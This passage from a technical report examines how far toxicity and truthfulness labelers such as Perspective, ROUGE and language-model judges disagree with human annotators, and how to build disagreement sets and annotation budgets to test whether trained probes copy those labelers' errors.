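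Kumar and colleagues looked at the 200 comments where Perspective's score and the average human rating were furthest apart, 100 in each direction. Two people sorted them by theme. Of the 100 comments that Perspective scored too high, 82% contained profanity that raters didn't mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although all five raters found it not at all toxic. Another 6% were merely negative ("Song sucks"), and 4% used a negative word for emphasis.

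Of the comments that Perspective scored too low, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, 17% were political messages that raters found toxic, 11% were adult content, and 9% were threats of violence or rape. Perspective could also miss a swear word because of a small change in spelling. "Nofuckingbody" scored 0.21, but 0.93 when written with spaces.

These percentages cover only the most extreme disagreements, and most of the other 30,000 are probably closer calls. The comparison also treats Perspective's score, which is a probability, as a measure of severity. If all five raters called a comment "slightly toxic", its average rating would be 0.25. A Perspective score of 0.95 would look like a large error, even though everyone agreed the comment was somewhat toxic.

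### Why do some studies find close agreement?

Results for Perspective range from near-total failure to close agreement with people, largely because researchers choose their texts so differently. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) is at one extreme. Its benchmark, SASS, has 250 short texts in ten categories, eight of which contain toxic remarks that Perspective is expected to miss, such as blackmail, stereotyping and sarcasm. For each category, the three researchers wrote 15 examples while checking them against Perspective, keeping toxic ones only if they scored below 0.5, and wrote ten more without checking. The human labels are averages of the researchers' own blind ratings.

 

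On these labels, Perspective's F1 score was 0.08. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags). Perspective flagged 34 of the 250 texts, but only about nine of those were among the 181 the researchers considered toxic. It flagged all 18 harmless examples that contained a swear word. GPT-3, an early general-purpose OpenAI language model, reached an F1 of 0.61 after seeing a few examples.

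The researchers selected most of the toxic examples because Perspective missed them, so the 0.08 shows that Perspective misses some kinds of toxic text, but not how often it does so in ordinary text. Piedras and colleagues also compared the two systems on 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark and found almost no gap. Perspective scored 0.48 and GPT-3 scored 0.52.

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) reports "substantial agreement" between Perspective and human annotators. The texts were AI-written descriptions of people in pictures, and most were harmless. They presumably contain little slang, quotation or sarcasm, so a classifier that relies on offensive words can do well on them.

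Perspective also did well on HateBench, a collection of model-written texts about 34 identity groups that people had labeled as hateful or not. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of 0.82 on HateBench, compared with 0.48 on comments written by people. Part of such a gap can come from the share of texts that are hateful. Within HateBench, Perspective's F1 was 0.93 on text from GPT-3.5, 72% of which was hateful, and 0.59 on text from Meta's OPT, 27% of which was. Labeling every text hateful would have scored 0.84 and 0.43. A developer therefore can't learn much from F1 about which texts a labeler gets wrong, and has to look at the texts where the labeler and people disagree.

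### Errors of a language-model judge

Many developers now use a language model as the labeler instead. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5 mini relabel the 7,838 original HateBench texts, and it matched the human label on 86.4%. Of the 1,066 mismatches, 748 were texts that people had called non-hateful and GPT-5 mini called hateful, and 270 were the reverse. GPT-5 mini judged the other 48 to be refusals to answer. Overall, it flagged as hateful about 18% of the texts people had called non-hateful, and it missed about 7% of those they had called hateful.

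The researchers also generated new texts with nine language models and labeled 900 of them by hand. GPT-5 mini disagreed with the hand labels on 112, or 12.4%. Again, most errors were false alarms, with 58 non-hateful texts labeled hateful and 19 hateful texts labeled non-hateful. Nearly all of the other 35 disagreements concerned whether a model had declined to answer, which would not matter for a hate-speech probe.

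Those 19 false negatives are too few to test a probe, because the measured share of these errors that the probe repeats would have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. Using the 270 false negatives in the original collection would reduce this to about six points. The original HateBench texts could therefore serve as a disagreement set for a hate-speech probe trained on GPT-5 mini's labels, without new annotation.

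The judge also had a higher F1 for texts about Christians (0.96) than for texts about Black people (0.76) or Asian people (0.75). As with Perspective, some of this gap may reflect different shares of hateful text, so a developer would need to compare error rates for each group before concluding that the judge is biased.

### Which kinds of text belong in the disagreement set?

The studies above suggest several kinds of text, or strata, in which to look for likely disagreements. The table shows what a probe would output for each stratum if it tracked a labeler with Perspective's tendencies, and what it would output if it tracked toxicity. The examples are invented.

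| Stratum | Example | Probe that tracks the labeler | Probe that tracks the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity mention | "My brother is gay and my best friend is Muslim." | toxic | harmless |
| Dialect | A friendly greeting in African-American English | toxic | harmless |
| Reclaimed term | A lesbian who proudly calls herself a dyke | toxic | harmless |
| Quoted abuse | "He called her a stupid cow, and I reported him." | toxic | harmless |
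| Friendly swearing | "Holy shit, congratulations!" | toxic | harmless |
| Sarcasm | "What a surprise, another genius who can't read." | harmless | toxic |
| Veiled hostility | "People like you would be happier somewhere else." | harmless | toxic |

The number of errors in a stratum can depend heavily on the labeler's threshold. At the threshold that Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 that were not hateful. One text that the detectors wrongly flagged begins "Gay people are awesome". The original HateBench results did not have this problem, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to the thresholds they chose.

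Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of tweets in African-American English scored above 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. These tweets had no human labels, so the difference doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. But they also had their model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective scored the continuations of African-American English tweets as toxic more often, while human annotators found similar levels of toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 texts per group, the study could have missed a modest real difference. A cleaner test would pair the same message in both dialects, because a probe that tracks toxicity should score both versions the same.

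Whether a reclaimed term or quoted abuse is toxic depends on who is speaking and why, which is information Perspective doesn't have. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it flagged reclaimed slurs and others in which it labeled replies opposing hate as hateful. People find these cases hard too. Welbl and colleagues' annotators were unsure whether quoting toxic text counts as toxic, even when the writer disagrees with it, and how to rate a reclaimed slur from an unknown author. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed slurs at all. Under that rule, the human reference label for a reclaimed slur in a chatbot's reply would be "toxic", so a classifier that flagged it would be right and the text would not belong in the disagreement set.

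SASS supplies examples of the last two strata. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.11 to the sarcastic remark that no one should live without water, electricity and schooling "except for poor people". It gave 0.36 to "We don't admit people from your race in this forum." Sarcasm can also lead a classifier to score harmless text too high, as when friends insult each other in jest, so a developer should sort sarcastic texts by whether the labeler scored them too high or too low.

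The choice of annotators matters most for texts about particular groups. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the targeted group rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. Whether a text counts as a disagreement between the classifier and humans may therefore depend on who rates it.

A text belongs in the disagreement set only if the actual labeler gets it wrong, so the developer should use the strata to find candidates and then compare the labeler's answers with the annotators'. The developer should also compute the probe's b separately for each stratum. False positives give clearer evidence of copying than false negatives, because a probe that misses veiled hostility may lack the information to recognize it.

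### What changes when Perspective closes?

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, a developer with a probe trained on Perspective's labels can still test it on texts with saved scores, but can't get Perspective scores for a chatbot's new replies, newly matched comments, or edited versions of old ones.

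Scores were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. If a probe was trained on the old labels but its disagreement set used the new ones, thousands of texts could have the wrong classifier label. The probe might then seem to diverge from its labeling classifier when it was reproducing an earlier version's labels.

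Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Researchers can still build disagreement sets from the datasets that also have human labels. The release contains identifiers rather than the texts, so users must get the texts from the original sources, and some are no longer available. The scores also come from a late version of Perspective and may differ from the labels that an older probe learned from. Someone could train a substitute classifier on the archived scores, but once Perspective closes, no one will be able to check whether the substitute makes the same mistakes as Perspective on new text.

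Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers for new projects. Developers can download Detoxify's weights and keep a copy, but its makers trained it on Jigsaw's data, and it shares many of Perspective's weaknesses. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name. Becker and colleagues avoided this by requesting a dated version, but a dated version works only while its provider keeps it running. OpenAI had already deprecated an earlier moderation model, so Becker and colleagues had to use its successor for part of their replication.

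## Where do automatic truth labels and human judges disagree?

A developer can count a truth labeler's mistakes only after someone has decided what its labels should mean. "Correct", "truthful" and "not a hallucination" can refer to at least four different properties of an answer, and a label that is accurate for one property can be wrong for another.

### What can a truth label mean?

Suppose a developer asks a model how many planets the solar system has, and it replies "Eight. Pluto lost its status in 2006." The question comes from an old quiz collection, which gives "nine" as the reference answer. The developer also gave the model a short encyclopedia passage that says there are eight planets but doesn't mention Pluto.

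| Property | Does the answer have it? |
|---|---|
| True of the world | Yes, astronomers have counted eight planets since 2006 |
| Matches the reference answer | No, the reference is "nine" |
| Supported by the source document | Only in part, since the passage doesn't mention Pluto |
| Believed by the model | The answer alone can't settle this |

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures truth about the world. The benchmark has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" counts as truthful. Lin and colleagues don't try to measure belief, because they consider it hard to establish whether a model knows an answer. Researchers who want labels for belief usually have to construct them, as Mallen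 and colleagues did by training models to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained the name Bob.

Salehmohamed and colleagues chose to judge answers by whether a source document supports them. Each question comes with a passage, and some passages don't contain the answer. If a model answers one of those questions correctly from memory, the answer is true but its label should be "hallucinated".

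In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define two rules that researchers often confuse. Let R be the reference answers. Under the strict rule, an answer is a hallucination if

some claim in it does not follow from R.

Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination if

some claim in it contradicts R, or is specific, checkable and false.

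If the reference answer is "Paris", both rules accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887", which has a false date. They differ on "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The added detail is true but doesn't follow from the reference, so only the strict rule labels the answer a hallucination.

Under the factual rule, the reference still counts as correct when an answer contradicts it. An annotator who followed the rule literally would reject the true planet answer, "eight", because it contradicts the reference, "nine". Annotators who label a disagreement set for real-world truth therefore need permission to overrule the reference.

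### How do the labelers work, and which way do they err?

The automatic labelers that need the least compute compare strings. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. Its score is usually the harmonic mean of the series' share of the answer's words and its share of the reference's words. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the series is one word long. That is all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer, so the score is 0.29. Common cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.5, so this correct answer would count as a hallucination. If the reference is the full sentence and the answer replaces "Paris" with "Lyon", the score is 0.83 and the false answer would count as correct.

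Entailment scorers are models trained to predict whether one text follows from another. When the reference is the starting text, they apply the strict rule by design. AlignScore, a related model, scores how well the content of two texts agrees.

Language-model judges read the question, the answer and an instruction, and many also receive a reference answer. *OpenHalDet* (2026) gives its judge lists of acceptable answers and typical wrong answers. Other judges rely on their own knowledge, read a source passage or search the web. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on human truth ratings, and its labels matched human judgments on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training.

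Valjakka and colleagues compared several labelers on the same 900 answers. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered 300 questions, drawn from two trivia collections and TruthfulQA. One annotator applied the factual rule to all 900 answers and found hallucinations in 401. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%. The table combines the results for the three models.

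| Labeler | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cutoff | 63 | 195 | 71.3% |
| Entailment scorer | 468 | 6 | 47.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, strict prompt | 255 | 15 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, factual prompt | 58 | 66 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 381 | 4 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 76 | 47 | 86.3% |
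| Claude Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 84 | 43 | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 54 | 58 | 87.6% |

ROUGE-L mostly missed hallucinations here because Valjakka and colleagues had tuned its cutoff to human labels, which resulted in cutoffs between 0.03 and 0.07. The answers were long and the references short, so the usual cutoff of 0.3 would presumably have flagged most of the correct answers as hallucinations.

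The two prompts differ mainly in one rule. The strict prompt calls any claim that the reference doesn't support a hallucination, while the factual prompt explains that the reference doesn't contradict a detail just by omitting it. GPT-5 mini did no better with a more elaborate version of the strict prompt and no worse with a shorter version of the factual one, so the rule caused the improvement, not the amount of instruction. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the added details from some answers, the share of correct answers flagged under the strict prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

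A probe trained on the strict labels could learn to detect added detail, and would then flag informative answers.

The prompt also changes the mix of errors in the disagreement set. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5 mini made 255 false positives (correct answers called hallucinations) but only 15 false negatives. Under the factual prompt, it made 58 false positives and 66 false negatives, a much better balance for testing a probe. Valjakka and colleagues have released the answers and human labels, and all three answering models are open, so other researchers could recompute the activations. However, each probe is specific to one model, which leaves between 32 and 56 mistakes per probe under the factual prompt. Even 56 mistakes are only enough to estimate b, the share that the probe repeats, to within about 13 percentage points. Also, 29% of the answers hit a length limit and stop mid-text, and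 automatic labelers agreed less with the annotator on these.

### What does GPT-5 mini's 95.3% agreement establish?

Fujikawa and Sato worried that a detector might learn its judge's idiosyncrasies, so they checked GPT-5 mini against TruthfulQA's human labels. They sampled 2,000 labeled answers and applied the two-step procedure they had used to label short answers for training. GPT-5 mini first compared each answer with the reference answers, then used only its own knowledge to recheck those it had labeled hallucinations. Fujikawa and Sato discarded the 147 answers that it relabeled as correct in the second step.

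| | Humans: incorrect | Humans: correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini: correct | 4 | 897 |

GPT-5 mini matched the human label on 1,766 of the remaining 1,853 answers, or 95.3%. In nearly all of the 87 disagreements, it marked a correct answer as incorrect, typically one that was hedged or incompletely phrased.

The 95.3% agreement rate excludes 147 answers that GPT-5 mini labeled as hallucinations in the first step but later gave contradictory labels. With those answers included, the first step's agreement with humans on all 2,000 answers would be between 88.3%, if humans had labeled all 147 correct, and 95.7%, if they had labeled all 147 incorrect.

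The same procedure discarded about 3% of the answers on TriviaQA but 18% to 25% on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that the models here were not shown. In these cases, the reference conflicts with the judge's own knowledge, so the reference may be outdated or incomplete, or the answer may be a correct alternative. Discarding such answers probably makes the training labels cleaner. But Fujikawa and Sato also removed them from the test data, and a deployed detector will encounter answers like them.

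The comparison also used different text from what Fujikawa and Sato's detectors monitor. Lin and colleagues wrote some of TruthfulQA's labeled answers themselves and rated others that models available in 2021 had generated. The detectors monitor newer Llama and Mistral models, which may hedge more or less often. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so GPT-5 mini may have seen its questions and answers in training, which could have raised the agreement.

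Some of the 83 could be mistakes in the human labels. When Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. They suspect the researcher made some errors, but the rate is higher than GPT-5 mini's 4.7%.

LongFact, whose prompts ask for long factual answers, has no reference answers. GPT-5 mini made both judgments from memory, and Fujikawa and Sato state that the TruthfulQA result doesn't establish the accuracy of these labels. There is also reason to doubt the labels because GPT-5 mini found hallucinations in a smaller share of the longer answers. For LLaMA-3.3-70B, it found one in 13% of test answers of about 240 tokens and in 5% of those of about 980 tokens. Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate fell from 20% to 10%. Longer answers have more room for errors, so the judge may have overlooked small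 ones in them. The prompts for the two lengths also differed, which could explain part of the drop.

Fujikawa and Sato did not run their detectors on the 87 disagreements, but doing so would take little work, because they already obtain activations for LongFact by passing saved text back through a model. They could do the same with the 83 correct answers that GPT-5 mini rejected and with similar answers from the 897 that it accepted. If a detector flagged many of the rejected answers and few of the accepted ones, it would probably have learned the judge's tendency to reject hedged or incomplete answers. With 83 rejected answers, the share flagged could be estimated to within about 11 percentage points.

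### Does a higher AUROC mean better labels?

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on Qwen-3-8B, which answered short factual questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA. The training labels came from ROUGE, AlignScore or a judge model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC, so Srey and colleagues recommend judge labels.

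Srey and colleagues changed only the training labels and kept the evaluation labels fixed. This is better than scoring each probe on its own labeler's labels, which could give a higher score to a labeler just because its mistakes are simple and regular. Jia and Mu's keyword rule, which a probe matched 99.9% of the time, would then score higher than almost any careful judge. But the fixed evaluation labels appear to be Gemini's, since they treat those as the ground truth. The probe trained on Gemini's labels therefore gains AUROC by repeating Gemini's mistakes, and any other probe loses AUROC if it gets those examples right.

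The human check is stronger evidence for the judge. An annotator labeled 100 answers from each dataset, searching the web where necessary.

| Labeler | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Gemini's labels are clearly better on SciQ and TriviaQA, though on PopQA the difference is two answers in 100. A higher AUROC on these datasets probably reflects better labels in part, but AUROC alone can't separate label quality from the advantage a probe gets when it is tested against the same labeler it was trained on. The annotator's labels could separate them, because they reveal 65 ROUGE-L mistakes and 11 Gemini mistakes among the 300 answers. Srey and colleagues could score every probe on the 300 answers, leaving out any it was trained on, and count how many of the 65 mistakes the ROUGE-trained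 probe repeats.

Response length can make labels easy to predict. Extra words lower a ROUGE-L score even when they are true, so a probe that measures length can do well on ROUGE labels. Srey and colleagues cite a study by Santilli and colleagues in which response length influenced both the correctness labels and the detectors' scores, distorting the ranking of detectors by AUROC.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) compares the labels from ROUGE and an LLM judge with human labels before re-evaluating hallucination detectors. The sample was 200 of Mistral's answers to factual questions, chosen to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. With a cutoff of 0.3, ROUGE was usually right when it flagged a hallucination but missed many others. The LLM judge found far more hallucinations and agreed more closely with the human consensus.

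When two labelers give conflicting yes-or-no labels, exactly one is right, so each human label shows which one made a mistake. Choosing these cases is an efficient way to find errors. But it reveals less about mistakes that both labelers make, and the agreement rates on these cases don't apply to ordinary answers.

### Labels from a judge with web search

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as a model writes, to catch invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, picked out the names, dates and citations and labeled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". On long answers, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, measured on labels from the same procedure.

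A human annotator independently checked 50 details by searching the web and matched Claude's label on 84%. A sample this small is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Obeso and colleagues also paraphrased Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 errors, and ran the labeling procedure on the resulting text. The procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

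Some of these mistakes are probably systematic. Obeso and colleagues counted "insufficient information" as hallucinated and prompted Claude to be skeptical of obscure claims, so a true but obscure fact can be labeled "hallucinated". They cite research that found directions in activation space corresponding to whether a model has information about an entity. A probe could use such a direction to predict which true facts Claude will fail to confirm.

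The error rates from the test with inserted errors allow a rough check on the probes. Scored against imperfect labels, a detector that was always right would have an AUROC equal to the average of the share of "hallucinated" labels that are correct and the share of "supported" labels that are correct. This average is 0.75 if a fifth of the details are invented and 0.82 if half are, and no other proportion raises it noticeably above 0.82. Yet the probes scored 0.85 and 0.87. Either Claude makes fewer mistakes on ordinary model output than on the altered Wikipedia passages, or the probes predict some of its mistakes. The 50 human-checked details are too few to decide between these explanations.

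Other results suggest that the probes learned something about correctness itself. They had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 on mathematics problems, which were not in their training data and whose labels don't depend on web search. They also did well on TriviaQA, but Obeso and colleagues kept only the TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. That rule removes many of the borderline answers on which a judge and a human are most likely to differ.

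Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the original model's answers. Obeso and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes mostly detect general signals of factuality. But the same procedure labeled every model's answers, so a probe that had learned patterns specific to Claude's labeling would also transfer.

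### Which answers belong in a truthfulness disagreement set?

The table lists kinds of answers that automatic truth labelers often mislabel. The examples are invented, and which ones a labeler gets wrong depends on its method and prompt.

| Stratum | Example | Likely automatic label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | On whether sugar makes children hyperactive: "Most studies have found no such effect." | incorrect | correct |
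| True added detail | On who wrote *Hamlet*: "Shakespeare, who came from Stratford." | incorrect | correct |
| Outdated reference | On the number of planets: "Eight", where the reference is "nine" | incorrect | correct |
| Alternative name | On who wrote *Middlemarch*: "Mary Ann Evans", where the reference is "George Eliot" | incorrect | correct |
| Partly true answer | On who first walked on the Moon: "Neil Armstrong, in 1968." | correct | incorrect |
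| Fluent falsehood | A long, well-written biography that names the wrong university | correct | incorrect |

A model may hedge because it is uncertain, and a probe that detects uncertainty would flag hedged answers even if every training label were right. The developer should therefore compare hedged answers that the judge mislabeled with hedged answers that it correctly accepted. The annotation rule must also cover answers like "I'm not sure", which TruthfulQA and Valjakka and colleagues both treat as not false.

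An outdated reference can lead the judge to reject a true answer, or to accept a false one if the model has learned the same outdated fact. A probe could learn to repeat these mistakes from clues such as the word "current" in the question. Answers like those that Fujikawa and Sato discarded on SQuAD would be a good place to look for examples.

Alternative names mostly cause errors in string matching. A strong judge model can recognize Mary Ann Evans and George Eliot as the same person and accept either name, so it may have almost no disagreements with humans of this kind. Salehmohamed and colleagues report that their two automatic labels conflict on paraphrases, partly supported answers and other borderline cases, so their data is useful for finding answers on which automatic labels and humans might disagree.

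Partly true answers require a decision about how much error makes an answer false. Valjakka and colleagues reject an answer if any specific detail is false, while Salehmohamed and colleagues use string matching, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, even if the rest is wrong. Automatic judges also have trouble with partly true answers. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented software in AI-written code, compared an automatic judge with human labels on 138 responses and found 94% agreement. Most of the disagreements concerned code that used a real software package but called a function that the package doesn't have.

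Fluent falsehoods are the hardest to collect because they are among the answers that the judge accepted. In the TruthfulQA check, only four of the 901 accepted answers were false, so an annotator would have to read about 225 to find one. Popular misconceptions may be unusually easy for a modern judge, though. When Srey and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to judge 104 claims about books, it labeled all of them true. They switched to GPT-5.4 mini for long answers because its labels matched human judgments much better on such claims. Another promising source is false statements that give the wrong relationship between real people and institutions.

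A developer can also find falsehoods that the labeling classifier accepts as true by inserting errors into true text. Claude missed 175 of the 904 errors that Obeso and colleagues inserted, which is enough to estimate, to within about seven percentage points, what share of them a probe also misses. But a model may represent an inserted error that it reads differently from a falsehood it wrote itself, so a probe that catches the inserted errors could still miss the model's own.

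## Which examples should humans annotate, and how many?

A labeler's mistakes are rare in ordinary text, so annotators spend most of their time on examples the labeler got right. GPT-5 mini disagreed with the human truth labels on 4.7% of Fujikawa and Sato's TruthfulQA answers. At that rate, people would need to label about 8,500 randomly chosen answers to find 400 disagreements.

### What does random sampling cost?

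The precision of b, the share of the labeler's mistakes that the probe repeats, depends on how many mistakes the annotators find. With n mistakes, the 95% margin of error is

±1.96 √(b(1 − b)/n)

For b near one half, this is about ±10 percentage points with 100 mistakes and ±5 with 400. So 100 mistakes are enough to distinguish a probe that repeats 75% of them from a control that repeats 40%, but even 400 would not reliably distinguish 55% from 50%. Estimating the difference between the flagging rates for false negatives and false positives takes more data, because each rate has its own sampling error. With 200 mistakes of each kind, the margin on the difference is still about ±10 points.

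The budget below uses the €16 an hour that Afzal and colleagues paid students to mark mathematics answers. The times and the numbers of annotators are assumptions, which a developer should replace with figures from a pilot of about 50 items.

| | Toxicity of a comment | Truth of a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | 5 | 2 |
| Assumed time per judgment | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Hours for 8,500 items (400 disagreements) | 236 | 1,417 |
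| Cost for 8,500 items | €3,800 | €22,700 |
| Cost for 2,125 items (100 disagreements) | €900 | €5,700 |

A more accurate labeler costs more to test. Excluding refusals, GPT-5 mini disagreed with people on 13% of the HateBench texts. At that rate, finding 400 disagreements requires about 3,100 texts, and the toxicity budget falls to €1,400.

Examples of one type of classifier error can cost far more to collect than examples of the other. False answers that GPT-5 mini accepted were so rare in the TruthfulQA check that annotators would have to read about 46,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100, or about 22,500 if they read only accepted answers. Reading only accepted answers would cost about €60,000 under the same assumptions, but this estimate is based on only four such errors and could easily be off by a factor of two.

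### Annotating only where the probe and the labeler differ

If people check only the items on which the probe and the labeler disagree, they will miss the mistakes that the two share. For example, suppose a labeler has mislabeled 500 of 10,000 items, and the probe repeats 300 of these mistakes and makes 190 others of its own. People would not check any of the 300 items that both got wrong in the same way.

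| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler right | 9,310 | 190 |
| Labeler wrong | 200 | 300 |

The probe and the labeler disagree on 390 of 10,000 items, so labeler agreement is 96.1%. Annotators check those 390 and find that the probe was right on 200. After the developer corrects the labels and rescores the probe, it appears to be right on 9,810 items, or 98.1%. Its true accuracy is 95.1%, because the probe and the labeler are both wrong on 300 of the 9,610 items that nobody checked, and the developer counted those as correct.

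The shortcut also makes b look like zero, however often the probe actually repeats the labeler's mistakes. It finds labeler mistakes only where the probe and the labeler disagree, and the probe has not repeated any of those.

In terms of the labeler's error rate e and the share a of correct labels that the probe matches, the score after checking is

apparent accuracy = (1 − e)a + e

This exceeds concept accuracy by eb and does not depend on b. The two probes compared earlier, which repeat 96% and 4% of the labeler's mistakes, would therefore both score 96.2%, although their true accuracies are 91.4% and 96.0%. A probe that copied its labeler exactly would score 100%, because there would be nothing to check.

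The 390 annotations are enough to show that the probe made ten fewer mistakes than the labeler on these 10,000 items, since shared mistakes count equally against both. A developer who only wants to know whether the probe is more accurate than its labeler needs no more annotations. But these annotations can't show whether the probe made 190 mistakes and the labeler 200, or the probe 490 and the labeler 500.

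### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepant analysis, and in the 1990s they argued about its use in evaluating chlamydia tests. The older method, growing the bacterium in cell culture, missed some infections that the new tests could detect by amplifying the bacterium's DNA. A specimen that was positive on the new test but negative in culture could therefore be either a false alarm or a real infection. Laboratories ran a further test on such specimens, reclassified the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

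Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this inflates both sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative). The inflation remains even if the further test is perfect. A later calculation, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually favors the new test and that its size depends predictably on the accuracy of the tests involved.

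The US Food and Drug Administration also advises against the method in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an older one agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect third test shows that the new test was right on eight of the other nine, and correcting the table for this raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211. The new test's true accuracy is 96.4%. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%, but the corrected table would give 97.8%. The older test made 15 mistakes and the new test repeated seven of them, so b, as defined for probes, is 47%. The corrected table contains only eight of the older test's mistakes, none of them repeated.

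The FDA adds that apparent agreement would rise even if a coin flip settled each disagreement. This is because a new label can turn a disagreement between the two tests into an agreement, but never the reverse.

Discrepant analysis has had defenders. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, by Green and co-authors, concluded that under conditions typical of the chlamydia studies, the bias in specificity is small, and generally smaller than the bias from treating culture as the truth. This makes sense because specificity is inflated only when both tests give a false positive for the same person, and culture hardly ever gives one.

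The estimate of sensitivity is more fragile, because it changes a lot if culture's specificity is even slightly below 100%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are infected and culture gives false positives for 1% of the others. If the new test gives those nine or ten people correct negative results, nobody re-tests them, and they count as infections that the new test missed. This lowers the estimated sensitivity, while infections that both tests missed raise it.

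So the shortcut does little harm when the two tests rarely make the same mistake. That was plausible for chlamydia, where one test grows bacteria and the other detects DNA. It is a poor assumption for a probe, because training rewards the probe for matching the labeler's answers. To use the shortcut, the developer would have to assume that b, the quantity in question, is small.

The FDA's remedy is to apply the best available standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the estimates for the sampling. In a 2003 draft of the same guidance, the FDA warned that the sample may have to be so large that testing everything is simpler. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect standard. They report that researchers typically don't recommend discrepant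 analysis, and that it is still unclear whether re-checking some agreements removes enough of the bias. Their doubt concerns studies in which the third test is imperfect, as human annotators also are.

### The 2026 re-labeling of SummEval and QAGS-C

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used much the same design to study hallucination labels. They suspected that language models score poorly on some benchmarks because the human labels are wrong. They used two collections of news summaries, SummEval (1,600 summaries) and QAGS-C (235), in which people had marked whether each summary was consistent with its article. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries, gave a reason for each verdict, and quoted any words they considered unsupported.

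The original label and the two verdicts did not all agree on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two of the researchers re-labeled all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. They kept the existing labels where all three agreed.

On QAGS-C, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points and Gemini's by 8.5. The FDA's coin can serve as a baseline for these gains. The conflicts include all of a model's apparent mistakes, so the model matches few of the original labels there. It would match about half of the new labels if they were chosen at random, which would also raise its accuracy.

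| | Matches with the original labels | Expected matches with coin flips | Matches with the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C, 41 conflicts: GPT-5 mini | 8 | 20.5 | 18 |
| QAGS-C, 41 conflicts: Gemini | 12 | 20.5 | 32 |
| SummEval, 100 conflicts: GPT-5 mini | 27 | 50 | 65 |
| SummEval, 100 conflicts: Gemini | 10 | 50 | 82 |

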